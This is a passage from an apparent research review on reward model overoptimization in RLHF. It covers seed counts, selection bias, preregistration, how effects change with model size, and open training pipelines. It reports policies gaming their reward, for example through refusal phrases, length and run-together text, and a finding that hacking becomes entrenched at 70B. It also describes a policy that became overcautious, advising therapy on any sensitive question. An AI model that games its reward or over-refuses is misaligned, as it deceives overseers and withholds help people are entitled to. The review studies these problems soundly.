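Coste and colleagues used only one seed in most of their PPO experiments, after seeing low variation across three seeds for several methods. Three seeds were a weak basis for that decision. They also varied only part of the process, since the ensemble results came from one set of five reward models, all trained on the same preferences. However, the single-model results were averages over those five models, so one unusually bad model could not have determined the baseline.

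The uncertainty-weighted policies won 63% of comparisons with noisy labels, 13 points above an even result. If chance in policy training shifts the win rate by about 2 points, it is unlikely to explain the gain. The experiment doesn't show how much the win rate would change with five new reward models or a new preference dataset.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward models far more thoroughly, but they report their reinforcement learning results without error bars. On the assistant task with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining scored higher than those whose members differed in fine-tuning at five of seven KL coefficients. At a coefficient of 0.01, the pretraining ensemble scored 2.65 and the fine-tuning ensemble scored 2.56.

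Without a measure of spread, we can't tell whether a difference of 0.09 would appear again after retraining. But the ensembles with different pretraining led at all four of the smallest coefficients, where the policy moves furthest, which makes chance in policy training a less likely explanation. The results could still depend on which reward models the team happened to train.

### Choosing the best configuration or checkpoint

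Trying many configurations and reporting the best one inflates the result even if none of them helps. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 3.1 points above their true mean. With three configurations the excess is about 1.7 points, and with 20 it is about 3.7.

Choosing the best of several settings favors the method with the larger search, as SignCert-PO had with Ono and colleagues' larger policies. If its six settings were equally good and runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the best would add about 2.5 points to its score on average. Selection could therefore explain SignCert-PO's 1.3-point lead on Reddit summaries with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, but it is unlikely to explain the leads of 8.4 points with the larger Pythia policy and 8.5 points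 on AlpacaFarm.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't fully solve the problem if one method's results vary more. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from two starting points, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.19 points for one starting point and 1.08 for the other. If these rough estimates are right, reporting the best of ten runs would add 0.3 points to the first and 1.7 to the second.

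A developer who needs only one good policy can deploy a lucky checkpoint, provided that it also performs well on new prompts. But the checkpoint's score overstates what the method would achieve in another run. To estimate that result, researchers have to keep the chosen configuration fixed and train again with new seeds.

Research on game-playing agents shows how much selection can distort a field. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. They found that comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs, and that one published ranking of two algorithms was probably backwards.

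Some papers had also reported the highest score during training, while others reported the final score. CURL, a newer algorithm, appeared to beat an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results. The change in evaluation also explained much of the reported gain of another algorithm, SUNRISE.

These agents learned to play from scratch, so the number of runs they needed doesn't carry over to language models. The selection problem also affects overoptimization research, so researchers should choose one stopping rule for both methods before they see the test results.

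### Choosing benchmarks and leaving out null results

If researchers test a useless mitigation on ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 40%. Small benchmarks also make false gains larger. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models on mathematics under standardized conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One benchmark, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

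Several of the models are versions of R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over ten decoding seeds, with standard deviations. AIME'25 is a newer set of problems from the same competition.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
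| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. FastCuRL improved on AIME'24 but not significantly on AIME'25. Of the models trained from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from Qwen2.5 base models specialized in mathematics, so the study does not show that such training generally fails.

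Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled repeatedly from released checkpoints without retraining them. Their results therefore show which released models are better than their starting points, but not whether the same methods would produce equally good models again.

Unpublished failures cause a further bias. Suppose a mitigation truly improves quality by 1 point, runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and many teams each test it with three seeds per method. Even if the teams know the true standard deviation, only about 9% will find a statistically significant gain, and those teams will report an average gain of about 4 points. If the others publish nothing, the literature will overstate the effect fourfold, even though every team that published reported its results accurately. Combining the published results can't correct this, because the missing results would lower the average.

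Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Hochlehnert and colleagues tested reward model mitigations. They also didn't estimate how many null results go unpublished, so their work can't show how much selective reporting inflates mitigation gains.

### A preregistered study with 24 seeds

Preregistration limits selective reporting by fixing the hypotheses, the main comparisons and the analysis before the experiment begins. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Dense rewards also give separate credit to the steps within a response. A program checked the final answers, so the study doesn't test mitigations for learned reward models, but its methods would suit such a test.

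The researchers made 1,668 runs with six models of up to 4 billion parameters and used 24 fresh seeds for their key replications. Methods run with the same seed shared training prompts and evaluation samples, which allowed paired comparisons. Each method had the same budget of generated tokens and was scored at the first evaluation once it had used up that budget, even if an earlier checkpoint had done better. The researchers corrected the main results within each study for the number of comparisons.

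Several conclusions changed when the team ran new seeds. Besides dense rewards, the team tested selecting training prompts of intermediate difficulty. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an apparent gain over six seeds did not replicate over 18 new ones. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gain averaged 2.1 points in the first studies and 1.2 points over 24 new seeds. The interval for the new seeds, from 0.5 to 1.9 points, implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between paired differences. With that much variation, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 24 pairs.

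Many seeds can't make up for a small set of test problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, prompt selection gained an average of 0.8 points across 60 seeds. When Singh and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling both the seeds and the 200 test problems, the interval for the gain included zero in each of the three studies behind that average. They then tested the policies from the last study on 1,543 further problems. The gain was again 0.8 points, but the interval excluded zero.

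The study also distinguishes between finding no significant difference and showing that two methods perform alike. The team chose a margin in advance, usually 2 points, and tested whether the difference lay within it. The dense reward that needed the least compute finished 1.1 points behind ordinary GRPO at equal training time, with an interval from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. This result established neither a significant loss nor equivalence, and the paper reports it as unresolved. Papers that claim a mitigation does not reduce quality need the same kind of test.

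The plans were internal files rather than public registry entries, so outsiders have to rely on the project's own records of when they were written and changed. Of the 34 plans with main training runs, 27 were last modified before the first main run. Six others changed afterward only in their comments, and the remaining plan had two dated amendments that added rules before the affected runs began.

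The runs took 1,468 GPU-hours in total, an average of less than one GPU-hour each. Even at 7 billion parameters, a single ODIN run took about 88 GPU-hours, so running 24 seeds for each of two methods would take more than 4,000. Repeating a frontier-scale run that many times would take far more compute, so developers have to rely partly on evidence from smaller models.

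## How overoptimization and mitigation gains change with model size

Evidence from small models helps a developer only if it carries over to large ones. Larger reward models may be harder to exploit, larger policies may be better at exploiting them, and either change could alter how much a mitigation helps. Researchers have to enlarge the reward model alone to learn whether size makes it more robust, and the policy alone to learn whether stronger policies exploit more. They have to train with and without a mitigation at every size to learn whether it still helps, which very few have done.

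### Larger reward models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes learned from the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy learned from a reward model of its own size. The team then scored every policy with the reward models trained on the other half of the data.

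The training and held-out scores agreed at first and then diverged, in one run after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter held-out model.

Bai and colleagues do not consider these experiments conclusive, because the training and held-out models may fail in the same ways. The comparison also favors the largest reward model. The judge was the same size and learned from the same kind of data, so its errors probably resemble that model's more than a small one's. The smallest policies were also at a disadvantage because nearly all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models. Their responses were therefore unlike the data used to train the reward models, and some of these runs became unstable and ended early.

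Overoptimization still occurred at 52 billion parameters. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. One 52-billion-parameter policy's harmlessness score had climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness score was still well within the usual range. The policy had overoptimized harmlessness, which was the easier objective, and underoptimized helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

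A more recent report on NVIDIA's open reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), compares reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. It evaluates the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, with and without a correction for style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the score depended heavily on the style correction, and the training curves showed the policy earning reward by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length was much more stable and the style-corrected score was the highest.

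The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME25, a mathematics competition. This is useful evidence because AIME25 gives credit only for correct answers, regardless of length or formatting. But the test is so small that the difference amounts to about one extra correct answer, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of variation between training seeds. On code benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

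*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found smaller benefits from a larger reward model. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy started with an average of 50.7 on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. With four sampled responses per prompt, it reached 52.3 under the smaller reward model and 53.5 under the larger one. With 16 responses, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6. On AlignBench, which tests general chat, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted to noise in the human preferences. If so, extra capacity helps with reliable labels, such as those in mathematics, but can hurt with noisy ones.

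Size also matters less than model family in some comparisons. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. The flawed response might cite an invented authority, drop a necessary caveat or answer a slightly different question. In the professional subjects, mainly law and compliance, the two responses are almost the same length. The paper measures how often eight open reward models score the good response higher on the 967 test pairs.

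InternLM2, the largest model at 20 billion parameters, was right on 79.9% of pairs. Two smaller Skywork models did better, with 82.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. InternLM2 scores higher than each of them on six of the 13 types of flaw, lower on five and the same on two, although Liu and colleagues say it does worse on most types. Its average is lower because of off-topic answers, where it was right on 67% of pairs and the Skywork models on 81% and 92%. Without those answers, InternLM2 would lead with about 84%, followed by the 3-billion-parameter model with 83% and the 8-billion-parameter model with 82%.

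Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model was clearly better. The 1.8-billion-parameter version was right on 70.0% of pairs, ten points less than the larger one. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the results of Bai and colleagues, who varied model size while keeping the data and training method fixed. It shows that a developer can't judge robustness by comparing the parameter counts of unrelated reward models. Because it uses fixed pairs, it also doesn't measure which flaws in a reward model a policy would find after thousands of training steps.

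### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues saw little sign that larger policies find errors in a reward model that smaller ones miss, since gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues' results look similar over a wider range of sizes. When they trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model, the larger ones started with higher scores, but reward rose with the square root of KL divergence at roughly the same rate for all of them.

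Hou and colleagues extended the range of model sizes tested to about 200 billion parameters, roughly the threshold for frontier scale. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved the average reasoning score of a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4% and that of the 200-billion-parameter policy by 1.9%. Larger policies also gained less with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model being smaller than the policy is not the only cause.

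A larger policy can gain less without exploiting the proxy reward more, because it starts with fewer mistakes to fix. Suppose the smaller policy starts at 50% and the larger at 75%. Gains of 4.4 and 1.9 points would then remove 8.8% and 7.6% of their errors, which are similar shares. Showing greater exploitation would have required reporting how far the proxy reward rose at each size while quality stalled.

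They did observe such a split when they trained the 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The training reward rose steadily, but benchmark scores made most of their gains early and then leveled off. Training the policy on the reward model's scores also yielded much less improvement than best-of-n sampling, which used the same reward model to pick the best answer from a batch. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the optimizer, and a mitigation that only corrects the reward model's errors wouldn't recover that part.

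Two 2026 studies of language model judges held the judge fixed and measured exploitation more directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges that either answered at once or reasoned first. Under the judge that answered at once, larger policies reached higher quality, as measured by a separate learned reference. Under the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but started to decline much sooner. Its quality peaked at around step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 320 and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may just learn more per step and so go through the same rise and decline in fewer steps. The study doesn't claim to distinguish these explanations.

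*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response met a list of written criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. Larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but they exploited GPT-4o mini about as much as smaller ones did. Among the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes.

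The trend was the opposite for direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of the parameter that limits KL divergence, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

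Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and moved much further under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and, with IPO, declined little or not at all. Runs with looser limits on movement generally did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about equally well.

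Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much each model relied on length. On held-out prompts, they fitted the equation

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = γ × length of y + error

The left side is the reward that a direct alignment algorithm implicitly assigns to a response, up to a constant. Length explained much more of this reward in smaller models, which suggests that low-capacity models rely on simple cues. A length penalty during training did not fix overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and may have made it worse, so length was not the only error.

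These results can't show whether larger policies exploit more, because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network. Enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model, and any benefit from a more accurate reward would hide an increase in exploitation. The results fit the finding that larger reward models are more robust at least as well as they fit an effect of policy size. Comparing published hacking rates across released models doesn't resolve this either, because those models also differ in training, prompting and architecture, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

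### Mitigations tested at more than one size

Some of the small-scale studies tested reward models of more than one size. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, whose members had different pretraining, beat single models by about 4 to 6 points at all three sizes. Coste and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted ensembles won about as often with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters as with 44 million. Wolf and colleagues found that ensembles of successive reward models helped at 160 million parameters but not at 70 million. None of these gains shrank steadily with size, but all the reward models were very small by current standards.

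Wang and colleagues' *Nemotron-Cascade* report reaches much larger reward models, and there the benefit disappeared. The team used three techniques to stabilize training. One was a KL penalty. Another was a sequence-level loss, which averages over the tokens of each response first, so that long responses don't carry extra weight. The last was reward shaping, which standardizes the rewards within a group of responses and then applies the function

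shaped reward = tanh((r − group mean) / group standard deviation)

A response that scores one standard deviation above the mean gets a reward of 0.76, and one that scores three standard deviations above gets 0.995, so an extreme score brings little extra reward. The table shows each run's best checkpoint before any collapse.

| Reward model and policy | Techniques | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-corrected | AIME25 |
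|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model, 7B policy | KL penalty only | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B reward model, 7B policy | All three | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B reward model, 8B policy | None | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |
| 72B reward model, 8B policy | All three | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |

With the small reward model, adding the sequence-level loss and reward shaping extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps and raised the ArenaHard score by 4.2 points, or 2.7 points after style correction. Adding reward shaping to the sequence-level loss slightly lowered the corrected score, from 46.6 to 45.8. With the large reward model, training was stable without any of the techniques, and scores were slightly better without them. The researchers now recommend them only when a run shows signs of instability.

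This supports the idea that mitigations help less when the reward model is better, but the 8-billion-parameter policy was also a newer and much stronger model, and the second comparison changed all three techniques at once. The differences of about one point with the large reward model are also small enough to be due to chance.

*HARVE* gives a cleaner view of a single mitigation across many reward models, although without training a policy. The method changes w, the weights that a reward model's last layer applies to its internal features. Liu and colleagues take pairs on which the reward model wrongly preferred the flawed response, and average the difference in features between the flawed response and the good one. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. They then subtract the part of w that lies along those directions:

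w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a reward model has two features, correctness and citations, with weights of 2 and 1. Suppose also that the flawed responses differ from the good ones only in having more citations. With α = 1, the new weights are 2 and 0, so adding citations no longer raises the score.

For each reward model, the team edited out the three or four types of professional flaw that the model did worst on in the training data. The next table shows accuracy on those types in the test data. The last column is the share of the original mistakes that the edit removed.

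| Reward model | Size | Before | After | Gain (points) | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 53.2% | 85.5% | 32.3 | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 58.9% | 78.9% | 20.0 | 49% |
| GRM | 3B | 46.5% | 82.9% | 36.4 | 68% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | 3B | 75.1% | 92.4% | 17.3 | 70% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 67.9% | 90.3% | 22.4 | 70% |
| FsfairX | 8B | 57.5% | 87.0% | 29.5 | 69% |
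| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 65.9% | 84.4% | 18.5 | 54% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 73.2% | 88.4% | 15.2 | 57% |

The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, gained the least, but the gain follows starting accuracy more closely than size. The edit removed 50% to 70% of the mistakes at every size, so reward models that made fewer mistakes to begin with gained fewer points. On the types of flaw that the team had not targeted, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for the largest model and rose by 4.4 points for the smallest.

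In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a mitigation on policies of different sizes. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. A basic reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusal. An improved reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how often the trained policies hacked the reward.

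| Policy size | Hacking with basic reward | Hacking with improved reward | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 |

Larger policies hacked less under both rewards, and the reduction in hacking from the improved reward shrank by almost two thirds between 2 and 32 billion parameters. But the improvement in the judge's quality ratings shrank by only about a quarter, from 1.19 points on a ten-point scale at the smallest size to 0.86 at the largest. With the basic reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning. Hacking rates alone therefore understate how much the improved reward still helped.

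A third reward added a keyword check for visual evidence, which policies could satisfy by naming objects without looking at the picture properly. It raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points over the improved reward at every model size, so using a larger policy did not make up for the mitigation's bad design.

The same study found that the ranking of reinforcement learning algorithms by robustness changed with model size. Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, which measures each response's reward against the average of the others, and DAPO, which uses separate upper and lower limits on policy updates. In the stress test, the policy earned +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO was clearly the most resistant at 2 billion parameters, but DAPO had the lowest hacking rate at 8 billion. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion,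 while GRPO's stayed between 48% and 53% and RLOO's stayed at 67–68% at all the sizes tested.

The researchers attribute GRPO's resistance to how it standardizes rewards. Suppose one of eight responses contains the phrase and gets a reward of 5, while the other seven get −1. RLOO gives the response with the phrase an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO subtracts the group mean of −0.25 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.98, which gives 2.65. RLOO therefore pushes the policy toward the phrase more than twice as hard, so a comparison at the same learning rate and number of steps partly measures how fast each algorithm optimizes. The ranking could change again if the learning rate and stopping point were tuned separately for each algorithm.

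The test also differs greatly from ordinary RLHF, because the reward is a fixed rule with an obvious loophole. The policies and the judge all come from one model family. Still, the inversion is a reason not to choose an algorithm from tests at 2 billion parameters alone. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found a similar instability in about 240 runs with eight post-training algorithms at four sizes up to 7 billion parameters, though it measured benchmark accuracy, not overoptimization.

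A technique that helps at one model size can do harm at a larger one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that fine-tune a model on a selection of its own outputs, using models that already had a specific fault. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, 58% of the runs on reward hacking reduced it. At 70 billion, none did, and hacking rose by 23% on average. The paper's hypothesis is that larger models carry out hacking strategies more coherently, which makes the behavior harder to disrupt. These methods don't change a reward model or the optimization against it, so the result is little evidence of how an ensemble or a KL penalty would behave at 70 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the side effects of RLHF itself, which lowered small models' scores on standard language tasks but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models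 when they answered without examples.

There is little other evidence on this question. There appears to be no published experiment that compares policies trained with and without a reward model mitigation at several sizes up to 200 billion parameters, let alone one with tuned baselines and repeated seeds.

### Why a gain might shrink or grow

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), shows how size could push a gain in either direction. Suppose a mitigation removes a share s of β, the coefficient that governs the losses, and leaves α alone. At the same distance d, the gain over the baseline is

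gain = s × β × d log d

Gao and colleagues found that β falls as the reward model grows, which reduces the gain from a mitigation. If a stronger policy moves further into regions where the reward model is wrong, d rises and the gain increases. For example, a mitigation that removes 20% of β produces a gain of 0.32 when β = 0.2 and d = 5. A larger reward model that halves β reduces the gain to 0.16. If the policy also moves twice as far, to d = 10, the gain rises to 0.46. With α = 1, all these points come before the baseline's peak, so early stopping would not help the baseline. The calculation assumes that the mitigation removes the same share of the losses at every model size, as *HARVE* roughly did with mistakes on its test pairs.

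If better reward models leave less overoptimization to correct, a mitigation's lead over a tuned baseline should narrow as the reward model grows, and the baseline should lose less quality after its peak. The *Nemotron-Cascade* results fit this prediction. In Ackermann and colleagues' study, gradient regularization lost its lead over reference resets in the run with the most accurate reward model, which also fits.

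If stronger policies find more of the reward model's errors, then larger policies trained against the same reward model should peak at a lower proxy reward, fall further afterward and benefit more from a mitigation. The early decline of the 8-billion-parameter policy under the reasoning judge fits this prediction, but the similar exploitation rates in the medical runs and the lower hacking rates of Yao and colleagues' larger policies do not. Most of this evidence comes from policies with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

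Frontier developers usually enlarge both models together, so the gain depends on whether β falls faster than d log d rises. No published experiment has measured both changes.

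## What open full-pipeline training runs show

A paper about one mitigation usually changes that component and keeps the rest of the training simple. A full recipe also includes a choice of preference data, several training stages and broad tests. By varying one part of it, researchers can see whether a mitigation still helps when the other parts are good, and whether the same effort would have improved results more on another part. They can also measure how much the mitigation lowers performance on tasks that the reward never covered.

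Publishing the data, code and checkpoints makes such a recipe more useful as evidence. If a team releases the model it had just before reinforcement learning, anyone can repeat that stage with and without a mitigation instead of rerunning the whole pipeline. Public logs also preserve failed runs, which papers often leave out.

### The summarization pipeline, rebuilt

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit summarization pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained the whole pipeline on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds at each size. The policy and its reward model were always the same size. PPO ran for a million responses with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a good one at each stage.

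GPT-3.5 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned models they started from, but they still had higher win rates among summaries of similar relative length.

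Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimized badly. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries contained long strings of words run together without spaces. At a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward. Both runs still had a higher total reward after the penalty, because the policies exploited errors in the reward model that added more reward than the penalty removed.

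The same settings worked for other seeds. If half of the runs at this size fail, a study with one seed has a one in two chance of missing the problem, and a study with three seeds has a one in eight chance.

The reward models differed greatly in how often they agreed with the judge.

| Size | Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
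| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, so raising its score could easily lower the judged quality. This suggests the weak reward model contributed to the failures. But the experiment increased the sizes of the policy and the reward model together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Accuracy on human comparisons was of little use as a warning, since it differed by only about six points between the smallest and largest models. It also varied between validation batches. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was right on 50.8% of one batch and 77.1% of another. The validation data came from 241 pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training data, which made much of it unfamiliar to the reward models.

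Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, some of which affect overoptimization even though nobody calls them mitigations. For example, a response that doesn't finish within the token limit gets a fixed reward of −1, which discourages the policy from rambling. The team shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average zero, which gives this penalty a reference point. They also use separate tokens to end a response and to fill unused space. If the same token is used for both, the model may never learn to stop, which can worsen RLHF's tendency to lengthen responses. Researchers who credit a mitigation with shorter answers should therefore check that the baseline handled these details the same way.

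The team tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their spread. It produced shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but policies trained with and without it performed similarly at equal length. Singhal and colleagues found similar results when they standardized rewards on WebGPT. Whitening seems to limit length more than it changes quality.

Rebuilding the pipeline also allowed a controlled comparison with DPO. When both were trained on the same comparisons in the same order, DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs than a separate reward model across all three model sizes and four seeds.

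### Larger reward models in a general-purpose recipe

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured how much each part of a general-purpose training recipe contributes. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.8 over tests of factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. With DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. Replacing DPO with PPO on the best dataset, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 62.2. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 62.8.

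A team with mediocre preference data would therefore gain far more from better data than from a larger reward model. Showing this requires testing data quality as well as reward model size.

The researchers trained reward models of both sizes on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons, and on a mixture of about 260,000. The next table compares best-of-16 sampling with PPO. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a length-controlled win rate judged by GPT-4. The best-of-16 column covers fewer tasks than the average after PPO.

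| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model almost doubled the gain from best-of-16 but added only 0.6 points to the average after PPO, mostly from GSM8k. Even that small gain is uncertain, because Ivison and colleagues report two averages for the setup with the smaller reward model, 62.2 and 61.7, without explaining the difference. They also give no spread between seeds for these averages.

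The larger reward model's clearer benefit was that it tolerated more optimization. With the 13-billion-parameter model, lowering the KL coefficient caused large drops in overall performance. Performance held up better with the 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers used a coefficient of 0.0325 with it instead of 0.05. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models lose less gold reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. It also fits the *Nemotron-Cascade* runs, where a 72-billion-parameter reward model made several stabilizing techniques unnecessary. A larger reward model can thus partly replace a strong KL penalty, so developers should tune the two together.

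Using several benchmarks also revealed overoptimization that AlpacaEval 2 alone would not have shown. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest KL coefficient, where GSM8k scores had dropped. When the team trained for three passes over the prompts instead of one, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, while scores on GSM8k and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise, program-checkable instructions) rose and then fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2, so the policy could keep raising its score there while getting worse at other tasks. Correcting for length did not remove this effect.

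The prompts used in PPO also mattered. With prompts from the GSM8k training set, PPO with the larger reward models raised GSM8k test accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, possibly because it generalized poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set lowered the average from 62.8 to 62.4 with the larger UltraFeedback reward model. When the researchers repeated the recipe with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the starting fine-tuned model's 61.3. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The researchers note only that mixed prompts did not help. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the new policy or an unlucky run caused the collapse, but it shows that a change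 that looks harmless in one pipeline can do serious damage in another.

### Releases that let others restart a stage

Several later recipes gave less weight to learned rewards. Tülu 3, released in 2024, used verifiable rewards, which are computed by a rule or test. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) adopted its practices in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In post-training, they used fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They released the weights, data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) continues this approach with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and releases the intermediate stages of their development.

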